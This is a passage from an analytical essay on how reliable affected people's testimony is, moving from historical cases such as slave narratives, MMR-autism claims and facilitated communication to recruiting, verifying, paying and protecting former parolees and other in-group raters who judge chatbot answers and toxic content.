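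Historians have used the interviews to support opposing views of slavery. A scholar quoted in Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016) says they helped historians of the 1960s and 1970s correct a field that apologists for slavery had dominated for decades. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Slave Narratives and the Civil War*, the new studies stressed the strength of enslaved families and communities and the shrewdness of their resistance. But The Lakefront Historian's *Situating the WPA Ex-Slave Narratives in the Historiography of American Slavery* (2014) describes several books that drew on the same interviews to present slavery as paternalistic, while major works on its violence made little use of them.

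Part of the explanation is who asked the questions. Most interviewers were white, and some came from families that had owned slaves. *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, from the Library of Congress, reports a comparison by the historian Paul Escott that also covered earlier interviews from Fisk University. Of the people who spoke to white interviewers, 72% called their food under slavery good and 26% expressed unfavourable views of their former masters. Of those who spoke to Black interviewers, the figures were 46% and 39%. Interviewers were not assigned at random, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gap. Another researcher found no sign that the interviewer's race affected answers about family relationships.

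Other things also distorted the record. Some interviewees were very poor and flattered interviewers they took for government officials who might help them. Most interviewees had been children or adolescents when slavery ended more than seventy years earlier. The project reached fewer than 2% of the former slaves still alive, mainly those who lived near its city offices. Some editors cut passages that went against white people's ideas about race relations.

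The Library of Congress concludes that the value of the interviews depends on the question. Plantation records are much better evidence on whether slavery was profitable, but the interviews are essential for understanding what slavery was like for the enslaved. The same people can therefore be the best source on one matter and a poor source on another. Even where they are the best source, they may hold back if they fear or need the person asking. A man on parole, for example, might hold back if he thought a chatbot survey came from the state.

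### Parents who blamed a vaccine

In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about twelve children with bowel and developmental problems. In eight cases, the parents or the child's doctor linked the start of the behavioural problems to MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Many other parents gave similar accounts of a healthy toddler who had the injection and soon afterwards stopped talking. Public health authorities maintained that the vaccine did not cause autism. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, after the UK's medical regulator found Wakefield guilty of serious misconduct. But most of the parents had not taken part in his research, so discrediting him did not show that they were mistaken.

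Large studies of whole populations tested whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 657,461 children born in Denmark. The rate of autism diagnoses among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. Diagnoses also did not cluster after vaccination.

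Honest parents could still have seen what they described, because children receive the first dose at about the age when signs of autism become noticeable. Suppose 12,000 autistic children lose words during their second year, at a steady rate of 1,000 a month, and all of them get the vaccine at the start of that year. Then 1,000 will lose words within a month of the injection even if it has no effect. Their parents see the loss closely follow the injection, but they don't see the other 11,000 families.

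Publicity can also change what people remember. In *Recall Bias, MMR, and Autism* (2002), Andrews, Miller and colleagues compared parents whose children were diagnosed before the vaccine scare with those whose children were diagnosed after it. Among parents of children who had lost skills, those in the later group more often recalled that the trouble had begun shortly after the injection.

The parents were right that their children had lost skills, although they misidentified the cause. Some experts had doubted that autistic children lose skills and suspected that parents had overlooked earlier signs. For *Validation of the Phenomenon of Autistic Regression Using Home Videotapes*, Werner and Dawson (2005) collected films of first and second birthday parties, which people who did not know the children's diagnoses then scored. At the first birthday, children whose parents reported a loss of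 skills communicated much like typical infants, but by the second they resembled other autistic children.

### Memories recovered in therapy

In the 1980s and 1990s, many American adults, most of them women, said that therapy had brought back memories of childhood sexual abuse. Some therapists believed that children often repress such memories and that therapy can retrieve them intact, while many memory researchers suspected that suggestive therapy was creating them.

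Loftus and Pickrell showed in *The Formation of False Memories* (1995) that suggestion can have this effect. They gave 24 people short accounts of four events from their childhoods. Three came from relatives, and the researchers made up the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping centre. Seven of the 24 said they remembered all or part of the invented event. Getting lost is much more ordinary than abuse, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often therapists implanted memories of abuse.

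Geraerts, Schooler and colleagues (2007), in *The Reality of Recovered Memories*, looked for independent support for memories of abuse, such as another person who reported abuse by the same perpetrator. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered their abuse, 37% of people who had forgotten it and then recalled it unexpectedly outside therapy, and none of the 16 people who had recovered their memories in therapy. Sixteen is a small group, and a memory without corroboration may still be accurate. Even so, the main warning sign was that somebody had been helping people to remember, and dismissing every recovered memory would have been wrong for many of those who remembered on their own.

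### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or arm of a disabled person, who appears to point at letters or type. The method came into use in Australia in the 1970s and spread widely. According to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, it seemed to reveal unexpected abilities in people with autism, cerebral palsy or intellectual disability. A court allowed a girl with severe intellectual disability to leave her institution and go to school after she apparently used this method to ask. In several American cases, the typed messages contained accusations of sexual abuse. If disabled people had written these messages, clinicians had badly underestimated them.

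Researchers could test this by showing the disabled person a picture that the facilitator could not see, or by showing the two of them different pictures. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues did both in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), whose abstract SUNY Cortland reproduces. When the two people saw different pictures, the only correct labels they typed were for the picture the facilitator had seen. *Controlled Studies*, a list on a website run by critics of the method, includes a similar study of 11 people. Their typed answers were correct when the facilitator knew the answer, but only three were even partly right when the facilitator did not know it or could not see the keyboard.

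Later work has not reversed these results. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, found nothing in the newer literature to show that disabled people write the messages. Defenders reply in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* that facilitators are meant to withdraw physical support as the user becomes more proficient. A person who learns to type without help would settle the question, but only for that person. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* reports traces of two writing styles in facilitated texts, one from the user and one from the facilitator. This counts against the view that users are entirely passive, but it cannot show who chose the content of a message, which is what matters when a message accuses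 someone of a crime.

Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the facilitators were determining the text without knowing it. They were often devoted to the people they helped, and many had known them for years, but they still mistook their own words for someone else's. As far as the tests can show, the disabled people had not testified at all, so this is not a case of affected people being wrong. The belief that they had spoken made it harder to notice that they had not. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?* quotes a warning from Wheeler and colleagues that treating such messages as a client's own preferences undermines any attempt to plan care around the client. The messages could lead to a change of home or medication that the client had never requested.

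Anyone who speaks for affected people can make a milder version of this mistake. A charity director may sincerely present what the charity wants as what prisoners want, and a former prisoner may do the same with his own wishes. His time in prison gives him evidence about his own life and some about the lives of current prisoners, but his opinions may still differ from theirs.

A developer can adapt the picture test to check a spokesperson. The developer would privately ask several affected people new questions, and ask the spokesperson, who has not heard their answers, to predict them and to give his own. If his predictions are closer to his own answers than to theirs, the developer has learned only his view. The same check would work on a relative, or on a language model instructed to answer as a parolee would.

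### Four kinds of claim

The table sorts the main claims people made in these disputes by kind. In some, people described what had happened to them, what they had seen, or what an experience was like. In others, they said what affected people wanted, what had caused a harm, or what policy should follow.

| Kind of claim | Claim | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Gay activists: being gay is not in itself a state of disturbance | Hooker's comparison supported them |
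| Experience | Formerly enslaved people: slavery was cruel | Documents supported published accounts; interview answers varied with the interviewer |
| Experience | Parents: our child lost skills | Home videos supported them |
| Experience | Therapy patients: I now remember abuse | Researchers found no corroboration for memories recovered in therapy |
| Wants | AIDS activists: patients want access and will break strict trial rules to get it | Researchers came to accept this, but many patients wanted proof first |
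| Wants | Facilitated messages: I want to move, or to go to school | In controlled tests, facilitators determined the messages |
| Cause | AIDS patients: ddC with AZT works better than AZT alone | A trial gave no support in patients who had already taken AZT |
| Cause | Parents: the vaccine caused autism | Population studies found no link |
| Policy | AIDS activists: license drugs sooner | Some of the same activists later asked for more evidence first |
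| Policy | Gay activists: remove the diagnosis | Psychiatrists did so and never restored it in full |

Testimony has been more reliable about experience than about causes, with some exceptions. The recovered memories failed as reports of experience, and the facilitated messages failed as reports of what people wanted. In both cases, a helper took part in producing the testimony. Unprompted testimony from people speaking for themselves about their own lives has a good record.

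Ten claims from six famous disputes can't establish a rule, and a different author might sort them differently. Comparisons within a single case are more persuasive because the same people made both kinds of claim, so differences in honesty or intelligence don't explain why they were right about one and wrong about the other. Parents who accurately described their children's loss of skills were wrong about its cause. AIDS activists understood how patients behaved in trials better than the researchers did, but many of them overrated ddC.

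The difference probably comes from the evidence each kind of claim needs. A man knows whether he is distressed without comparing himself to anyone, but to find out whether a drug or a vaccine caused something, he would have to know what would have happened without it, which he can't observe in his own life. Lidal Dror's exception for claims about how people feel fits this explanation.

Claims about experience may survive partly because they are hard to refute. It is harder to prove a man wrong about how prison felt than to prove a parent wrong about a vaccine, which a cohort study can do. Outsiders did check a few claims about experience, through Hooker's tests, Jacobs's letters and the birthday films, and those claims passed. Even sincere first-hand reports have other difficulties, since people can adapt to bad conditions, and patients often put a different value on an illness than the general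 public does.

Claims about policy are the hardest to accept on the basis of experience alone, because they combine all the other kinds of claim and also affect people who have said nothing. Affected people often disagree about policy too. Some women campaigned against their own right to vote, and deaf people have disagreed about cochlear implants.

The former parolees' objection to the chatbot's advice contains claims of every kind. A man can say with authority that he would not feel safe confiding in a therapist employed by the parole department, and that he would want a warning. The claim that candour in therapy sends people back to prison is causal, and testing it would take records of men who confided and men who did not. Whether chatbots should stop recommending this therapy depends on the result and on the interests of men whom the therapy would help. A single rating of the chatbot's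 reply would combine these judgments, although the developer has reason to trust some more than others.

### Why remembered cases are a biased sample

People remember a dispute because of how it ended. When a group suffers contempt and then proves the experts wrong, it makes a good story, and the group's members have a motive to keep telling it. Few accounts survive of groups that were wrong about something minor.

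The historical record can be badly misleading when some outcomes are more likely to be remembered than others. Suppose affected people have contradicted experts in 1,000 disputes and were right in 200 of them. If one in ten of the disputes they won becomes famous, but only one in a hundred of those they lost, history books will contain 20 victories and 8 defeats. A reader would conclude that affected people are right 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. The bias can also run the other way, since a doctor who has spent years answering questions about vaccines may mostly remember disputes in which affected people were wrong.

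Several kinds of case are missing from the historical record. Nobody wrote a history of conflict when affected people and experts agreed, and if affected people were right but never convinced anyone, the official account still records them as wrong. Other disputes stay open for decades, so neither side of the debate about lived experience gains much from citing them. Epstein mentions a 1992 conference on Lyme disease whose organisers reinstated rejected talks under pressure from patient groups, which annoyed one scientist on the programme committee.

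Even in the famous cases, it can be hard to tell whether the activists were right or only won. The APA's referendum showed what psychiatrists would vote for. Hooker's comparison is better evidence that the activists were right, because she published her results years before their protests could have influenced them.

To get a fair sample, researchers would have to choose the disputes before anyone knew how they would end. For example, they could take every statement that patients made at a regulator's public hearings over ten years. They would record each specific claim, its kind, what the experts believed at the time, and whether the speaker had the condition, cared for someone who did or worked for an organisation. Other people, who did not know who had made each claim, would then judge it against later evidence. The researchers would also have to report the claims that nobody could settle,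 since many of them would probably be about experience.

They would also need a comparison group. Most people who contradict a scientific consensus are wrong, so a low success rate for affected people might still be impressive. If affected people were right in 20% of their disputes with experts and other critics in 5%, being affected would be an advantage, even though experts would still be right in four out of five disputes with affected people. A developer choosing between former parolees and randomly selected crowdworkers needs to know how affected people compare with other laypeople. The famous cases mostly compare them with experts, which is a harder test than the developer needs.

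### Patients and trial enrolment

Medical research offers some quantitative evidence. Patients and members of the public now often help to plan and run clinical trials, and supporters defend the practice with versions of both the entitlement and knowledge reasons. In *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, a review in the *BMJ*, Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018) asked whether this involvement makes other patients more likely to join a trial and stay in it.

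The main analysis pooled seven randomised studies, in which patients or other laypeople had mostly helped to write or deliver information about the trial. This involvement multiplied the odds of joining by 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 100 out of 1,000 patients would normally join, about 14 more would join with this involvement (plausible range 1 to 30). Some of that small gain may come from other changes researchers made at the same time, such as professional graphic design.

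A second result is more directly relevant to affected raters. Involvement multiplied the odds of joining by 3.14 when at least one of the people involved had lived experience of the condition, as a patient or a carer, but by only 1.07, close to no effect, when nobody did. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.02).

Crocker and colleagues call this finding exploratory, and there are good reasons for caution. It comes from a wider set of 19 studies, 12 of them not randomised, and the reviewers judged all 12 to be at serious or critical risk of bias. Studies that involved people with lived experience may have differed from the rest in other ways. When a study's authors neither mentioned lived experience nor replied when asked about it, the reviewers assumed there had been none. They also planned to compare the studies on eleven characteristics, and only lived experience showed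 a significant difference. If none of the eleven mattered and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result as strong as P = 0.02 would be about 20%.

Results varied widely between studies. In one, Catholic church partners, some of them at high risk of diabetes themselves, designed and helped run a recruitment drive among Mexican Americans, and the odds of joining were more than 13 times as high as with other methods. In another, churches were less successful than the health system at recruiting African Americans with diabetes (odds ratio 0.41). The investigators suggested that people may not have wanted fellow churchgoers to know about their illness. Neither study was randomised, but the second gives some reason to think that belonging to the same community can make people less willing to come forward.

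The evidence on whether patients stay in a trial after joining was inconclusive. The odds ratio was again 1.16, but the confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 4.14, and none of the studies in that analysis had involved anyone with lived experience of the condition.

Enrolment is also a narrow measure. It shows whether patients can help researchers make an offer that other patients want to accept, but not whether they can tell which treatment works. Crocker and colleagues found no study that measured how enrolment or retention changed when patients helped choose a trial's question or design the trial, which were the AIDS activists' main areas of work.

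## Defining, finding and verifying affected raters

A developer who wants to recruit former parolees as raters first needs to define the group. The developer then usually has to advertise and take the word of whoever replies, whereas a hospital that wants diabetic patients for a trial can find them in its medical records.

### Who belongs to the group

For the parole chatbot, the developer could define affected raters as people with direct experience of parole, such as a man who finished parole ten years ago. The developer could also include families and carers, such as the sister who drove him to his appointments. A demographic definition would cover everyone in a population with many parolees, although most have never been on parole. A definition by exposure would cover everyone the chatbot's answers reach, including a prisoner who will be released next month and ask it what to do.

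Direct experience suits raters recruited for what they know, and exposure suits those recruited because they are entitled to a say. The sister is harder to classify because she may have noticed things about parole that her brother missed, and she has her own stake if his return to prison would leave her paying his half of the rent. But she can't report what he felt, so the developer should record that her answers come from a relative.

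Researchers often fall back on demographic categories, which crowdwork platforms let them select with a filter. Munir and colleagues recruited 104 people this way through Prolific for their study of ambiguous hateful posts, aiming for half with lived experience of the topic and half without. For posts about gender and sexuality, raters counted as having lived experience if they were gay, bisexual, asexual, non-binary or female. The comparison group was heterosexual men. A heterosexual woman would therefore count as having lived experience even if a post concerned gay men. The filter could also miss people with lived experience, since a heterosexual transgender man who had registered as male would be put in the comparison group.

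The researchers also asked each rater about their connection to the topic, and the answers matched the filters for 97 of the 104. All seven mismatches were comparison-group raters who reported direct personal experience. Five of them were among the 12 people in the comparison group for religion, a much higher mismatch rate than the 7% overall. The filter for that group admitted native-born people who were Christian or not religious, so it would have admitted someone who grew up in a minority faith and left it.

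A question about a specific event leaves less room for such errors. "Have you been on parole in California in the past ten years?" has a clear answer, while a juror or a prison guard could truthfully say yes to "Do you have experience of the justice system?"

Defining affected raters by place can also miss people. *Pluralis v0.1* required raters to have lived experience of the country concerned. Its Hindi and Tamil groups in India had four raters each, all of them Hindu, so none had experience of belonging to a religious minority there. Yet religious insensitivity was a more prominent theme in the Indian prompts than in those from other countries. The group that rated in Indian English was more mixed, with two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic.

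### Where to find raters

Crowdwork platforms are the easiest place to start. In a survey of researchers, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), the most common choices were Prolific (53%) and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk, 47%). Even on large platforms, rare groups are small. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of active Prolific workers in the United States at about 102,000. If one in 300 were on parole, there would be about 340 of them. The real number is probably lower, because someone just out of prison is unlikely to have set up an account. Platforms can reach almost no one who is still in prison.

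Professional networks reach fewer people but can find members of a particular group quickly. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a study of reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the people they target have adopted for their own use. Fifty-four people filled in the first questionnaire. Five did not want to rate posts, eight later declined, and 21 finished the task, a loss of 61%. The researchers had hoped for 45, which at that rate would have taken about 116 applicants. They chose these networks partly to find people with similar education and knowledge of AI. Members of the same groups with no interest in machine learning would have had little chance of seeing the invitation, and the researchers don't claim that their findings apply more widely.

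A developer can also pay a vendor to recruit raters. Vendors supplied most of the raters for *Pluralis v0.1* in India, Singapore and South Korea. Vendors can find local, bilingual raters in several countries at once, but the requirement for relevant work experience excludes people whose only qualification is lived experience. The developer may also learn little about the people hired. Only 34 of 107 contributors in Singapore and South Korea answered the project's voluntary survey. The Singapore vendor did not record raters' religion, although they had to judge whether answers offended religious values.

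Community organisations can reach people who would never join a platform or a professional network. CIP used them to reach people returning from long prison terms. They miss people who avoid the organisation or have fallen out with it, and a director who chooses which members to send may choose those who agree with him. Trust in the organisation doesn't always help recruitment, as churches' mixed results in recruiting for medical trials show.

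A developer should therefore report how many people each recruitment channel lost and at what stage. If most of the losses come after raters see the first examples, those who remain may be the people the material hurts least.

### A benchmark that did not recruit affected people

Some projects study a group without trying to recruit its members. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) tests whether language models prefer stereotypes about veterans and people displaced within their own country. A language model wrote most of the Ukrainian test items, and 50 people checked them. Afterwards, 34 of the 50 answered a survey. Ten said that they or someone close to them had displaced status (six) or veteran status (five), so one person must have reported both.

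The survey did not separate personal from family experience, so the ten may include no veterans. Another 16 of the 50 annotators did not answer, so between 10 and 26 had some personal or family connection. Some connections would have turned up by chance, because about one person in eight in Ukraine is internally displaced. Most of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 20 of the 34 lived in one city in western Ukraine.

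Veterans may have judged the items differently. Makovska and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 86% of Ukrainians expected veterans to face psychological instability, compared with 50.5% of veterans themselves. They also asked annotators how serious the consequences would be if many people believed each stereotype. Each of the 120 stereotypes received two scores from 0 to 100, and for 19 of them the scores differed by at least 40 points. Because none of the raters were known to be veterans or displaced people, nobody can say which score those groups would consider more accurate.

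Two outside sociologists, one specializing in veterans and the other in displacement, reviewed the list of stereotypes. They could check whether it matched the research, but they could not represent the groups. Makovska and colleagues acknowledge this and list the make-up of their annotator pool among the benchmark's limitations.

### False claims of membership

Recruiting people because they belong to a group gives outsiders a reason to pretend that they do too. *Lie for a Dime* (2017) describes four studies on MTurk in which a substantial number of people misstated details such as their demographics or what they owned in order to qualify. Some could read the requirement in the study itself, while others worked it out after being turned away or from experience with similar studies.

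Even if few people lie, they can make up much of a panel. Suppose that 2% of a pool of 10,000 people have been on parole and that 2% of the others falsely say they have. The developer will admit all 200 former parolees and 196 of the other 9,800. Only 200 of the 396 people admitted, about 51%, are genuine, although 98% of the pool answered truthfully. In general,

share of genuine members = p ÷ [p + f × (1 − p)]

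where p is the group's share of the pool and f is the share of outsiders who claim to belong. The formula assumes that every real member says so. If half of the former parolees hide their past, only about 34% of the panel will be genuine. The size of the group matters just as much. With the same rate of lying, a group that makes up 20% of the pool would give a panel that is 93% genuine, but for a group of one in 300 the figure would be 14%.

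The true rate of lying may be well above 2%. University of Pennsylvania researchers told some people that a paid survey was only for those who had recently had a flu vaccination, and others that it was only for those who had not. According to Penn Medicine, about 63% of the first group said they had been vaccinated, compared with 42% to 47% of the second. The researchers calculated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of participants lied about their eligibility. If 10.5% lied to join the parole panel, only 16% of the panel would be genuine. But a flu vaccination is easy to lie about, and fewer people would probably invent a prison record.

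Impostors usually make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose 80% of former parolees object to the chatbot's answer, compared with 30% of everyone else. If half of the "former parolees" on a panel are impostors who answer like everyone else, the panel will show 55% objecting, and the gap will shrink from 50 points to 25. Impostors could instead exaggerate the gap if they try to answer like former parolees. The vaccination study's researchers told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the university, that they saw no evidence that lying about eligibility affected answers to later questions. That offers little reassurance about affected raters, who are recruited because their experience should affect their answers.

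Impostors also appear in interviews, where lying takes more effort. *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research* (Gray, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 23 health studies that described how they dealt with impostors. Eighteen had found some, and the estimated share of fraudulent participants ranged from 3% to 94%. Researchers who have had trouble with impostors are more likely to describe how they dealt with them, so these figures don't show how common the problem is overall.

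For *Too little, too late*, a study of young adults with migraine, researchers collected basic details and phone numbers before inviting anyone. They still judged two of the three people in one focus group to be impostors, because their introductions did not match their forms. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* reports seven suspected impostors in its first two online groups in the UK. Among other signs, they seemed unfamiliar with British supermarkets. Impostors in a group can also spoil the answers of genuine members, who may respond to invented experiences.

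### Answers written by AI

A genuine former parolee can still ask a chatbot to do the rating for him. To measure how often Prolific workers do this, Sehgal and colleagues took 408 who used ChatGPT weekly and matched their chat histories to records of their 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had answered a question or materially contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions. In 55% of these cases, it supplied something subjective or specific to the person, such as an attitude or an evaluation, which is what raters are supposed to provide.

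Twenty-one of the 408 workers, or 5%, made 64% of the assisted submissions. One such worker would barely affect a survey of thousands, but a panel of ten former parolees could lose a tenth of its ratings if one member used a chatbot throughout. Refusing payment rarely served as a deterrent, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions visibly forbidding AI. The 1% figure could be too low, since many of the workers also used other AI services, or too high for Prolific as a whole, since it comes only from regular ChatGPT users.

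The problem can be far worse on other platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use mainly when people copied the questions and pasted in long answers from elsewhere, or admitted using it. They suspected 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on MTurk. They could not be certain who had used AI, but measurement error is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

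Suspected AI users were also more likely to say that they had flown a drone or seen a delivery drone. If that pattern holds for other topics, a screener that asks for first-hand experience will let in a disproportionate number of AI users, whose answers are the least useful. The evidence for this is weak, because 41 of the 46 suspected users in Xu and Malkin's figures were on MTurk, so the difference may come from the platform rather than from AI use.

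Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, though nobody had asked them not to.

Asking people to avoid AI takes little effort and may help a little. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by none of the 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it and by four of the 50 they had not asked, a difference that could be due to chance. When they disabled pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of the responses were low quality, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Munir and colleagues also disabled pasting, but on Prolific, where people may be more willing to write their own answers. Neither measure would stop a worker from reading a chatbot's verdict and clicking on a score. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted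 submissions involved ratings, choices or other fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check.

### Checking claims without driving people away

The simplest defence against false claims is to hide the requirement. A developer can ask about parole among twenty unrelated questions and, some weeks later, invite the people who said yes to do a separate task. If this cut false claims in the example from 2% to 0.2%, the share of genuine raters would rise from 51% to 91%. A decoy question, such as one about a parole office that doesn't exist, can catch more liars. Hiding the requirement intrudes considerably on privacy, because the developer must ask 10,000 people about their criminal records to find 200. Most of them will never take part in the study, and they can't give informed consent to a purpose the developer is hiding.

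Gray and colleagues suggest repeating some of the eligibility questions in the main survey and looking into any inconsistencies. Repeating questions takes little additional privacy from raters and would expose careless impostors, although a careful one can keep notes of earlier answers. Honest people may also give inconsistent answers. A man may finish parole between the two surveys, and someone unsure of their gender or diagnosis may sincerely answer differently each time. Gray and colleagues explicitly distinguish this kind of ambiguity from fraud.

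A developer can also interview applicants or ask for documents. Parole papers would show whether most applicants have been on parole, but they would also link a man's legal name to whatever he later says about his parole agent, so the people with most to lose would be the most likely to refuse. Questions about everyday details are less intrusive, and former parolees could help to write them. But *A call for action on imposter participants*, an editorial about mental-health research with young people, warns that people interviewed online can look up suitable answers during the interview.

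Rejecting people over common warning signs can exclude genuine participants. Gray and colleagues list very short emails, odd email addresses, early questions about payment and a camera that stays off. A man who has just spent twenty years in prison may write two-line emails from a new account, need to know when he will be paid, and not want a stranger to record his face. Gray and colleagues treat each sign only as a reason to investigate. The food-video study likewise excluded no one merely for asking about payment or staying off camera.

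Community members can do some of the checking. Gray and colleagues describe a protocol for research with LGBTQ people in which community members serve as co-investigators or advisers and try out the screening questions. A developer could go further and accept people whom an organisation vouches for. But the organisation would then know who had taken part, and people without an organisation to vouch for them would be excluded unless the developer offered another way to join.

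The choice of recruitment channel may keep out more impostors than any test. If 800 of an organisation's 1,000 contacts are former parolees and 10% of the other 200 lie, only 20 impostors would join, and about 98% of the panel would be genuine. Because former parolees are so rare among an open platform's users, the platform could match that only if an extremely small share of the others lied. A sensible scheme would recruit mainly through several independent organisations and use a platform, with a hidden screener, to reach people those organisations don't know. None of these checks would stop a genuine member of the group from exaggerating his ratings.

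### Pay and protection

Low pay does little to deter impostors. In the vaccination study, people offered $20 lied no more often than those offered $5. But Gray and colleagues cite a review of 15 studies whose authors all named money as a main motive for impostors. Both findings can be right, since any payment may attract impostors even if raising it from $5 to $20 makes little difference. The vaccination study tested only three amounts, in a survey, so it can't show how offering $100 for an interview would affect lying.

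Gray and colleagues also suggest replacing payment with a prize draw, because a guaranteed reward attracts more fraud. This would be a bad deal for affected raters, since most would revisit a painful experience and receive nothing. Some patient advocacy groups want much higher payments for people who contribute their lived experience.

Pay varies widely across AI studies. Munir and colleagues paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. Chance and colleagues gave a $45 gift card for the rating task and $15 for an interview. For the Ukrainian benchmark, the first 16 annotators received scholarship hours, while the 34 in the second round were unpaid volunteers. Raters may still be upset the evening after a task, and an hourly rate does not compensate them for that.

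The work can be distressing even without graphic material. Before rating posts, some raters in Munir and colleagues' study talked to a chatbot about their own lives, and several described discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers limited the conversation to five turns, ended it gently and did not press people who said little about sensitive subjects. They argue that anyone who uses the method on a large scale should treat emotional labour as a burden on workers.

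Protecting raters from distress can conflict with recruiting those who are affected. Makovska and colleagues had no ethics board to review their study, and their call for annotators advised people sensitive to the topics not to join. This advice may have spared some veterans and displaced people distress, but it also discouraged the people best placed to judge the stereotypes. According to *Pluralis v0.1*, one of its vendors, DesiCrew, assesses candidates' resilience before hiring them for disturbing work. If resilient people find the same material less harmful, a panel chosen this way will underestimate the harm to less resilient people.

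Another vendor, Welo Data, asks raters to opt in to sensitive content and lets them withdraw at any time without consequence. A developer recruiting affected raters could also show applicants a few typical items, let them decide whether to take part, and pay them in full if they skip some. The developer should also count how many raters skip each item, since an answer that several former parolees can't bear to read may be among the most harmful. The vendors also describe breaks, shorter shifts and access to a counsellor, which make the work easier but don't change who does it.

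Affected raters may also need protection from other people. If a parolee writes that he lied to his therapist, his parole agent could use that against him. Munir and colleagues use platform IDs only for payment, remove them from the published data and check people's stories for identifying details. Small groups need extra care. *Pluralis v0.1* names four home towns and cities for its four Tamil raters in India, which could help a neighbour or employer recognise one of them. Before a former parolee accepts the work, the developer should tell him who will see his answers and whether a court or the parole department could demand them.

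## Testing whether affected raters judge differently

Recruiting and protecting former parolees costs a developer more than hiring the first crowdworkers who apply. The knowledge reason justifies the expense only if the two groups rate answers differently and the former parolees' ratings are better. Researchers have looked for differences mainly in ratings of insulting and hateful language. They compare *in-group raters*, who belong to the group a text is about, with *out-group raters*, who don't.

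### African American and LGBTQ raters

Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) made a large early comparison in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* They took 25,500 comments from a defunct platform for discussing the news, choosing a third for mentioning African Americans, a third for mentioning LGBTQ people and a third for mentioning neither. A vendor recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They also marked narrower faults such as threats and insults.

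The pools hardly differed on average. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's (95% confidence interval 0.939 to 0.976). If LGBTQ raters called 100 comments in 1,000 toxic, control raters would call about 96 toxic. The gap between control and African American raters was smaller and could be due to chance. The widest gap was over threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times the African American pool's. On insults, African American raters were slightly more lenient than the control pool.

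The pools disagreed more about individual comments than their overall averages suggest. On a four-point scale, the average toxicity scores of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point for 12.4% of comments, and the figure was almost the same when the LGBTQ pool was compared with the control pool. These differences ran in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall averages. One sarcastic comment said a man wasn't brown enough to be labelled a terrorist. All the control raters found it toxic and none of the African American raters did, perhaps because they read it as mocking a double standard. Another comment said that a killer was black and his victims white, and added that the writer was just saying. All the African American raters found it toxic and none of the control raters did. Goyal and colleagues picked both examples from the 100 comments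 with the widest gaps, so they show what can divide the pools but not how often it happens.

The study may understate how much the communities differ. Candidates for every pool had to score at least 75% on a 50-question test of the designers' standard, and the vendor kept the best performers. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but people who agree with the designers on everything else may be unusually alike. The averages also include comments unrelated to a rater's own group, and an LGBTQ rater may have no special experience with the subjects of those comments.

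Goyal and colleagues then trained three copies of BERT, an early language model, each on one pool's labels. They measured how often each copy gave a toxic text a higher score than a harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test statements about hate speech, the copy trained on LGBTQ labels did best (0.792), followed by the control copy (0.746) and the African American copy (0.709). On news comments the order reversed, with the African American copy at 0.914, the control copy at 0.903 and the LGBTQ copy at 0.869. In-group labels therefore didn't consistently improve detection. The correct answers for both tests also came from people who weren't selected for their identity, so a copy could lose points because it had learned what its raters knew.

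### ModelCitizens

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared in-group and out-group raters for eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The dataset has 6,822 posts, all written by a language model. For 4,302 of them, GPT-4o invented a comment before and after the post. The 828 raters came from Prolific and all lived in the United States. Three in-group and three out-group raters scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group it targeted, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

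In-group and out-group raters reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Out-group raters were usually harsher, giving higher scores to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but they gave lower scores to posts about Asian people. A developer who recruits affected raters to catch more harm could therefore end up with fewer posts flagged. That may still be an improvement if the extra flags were mistaken, for instance because out-group raters took a reclaimed slur at face value.

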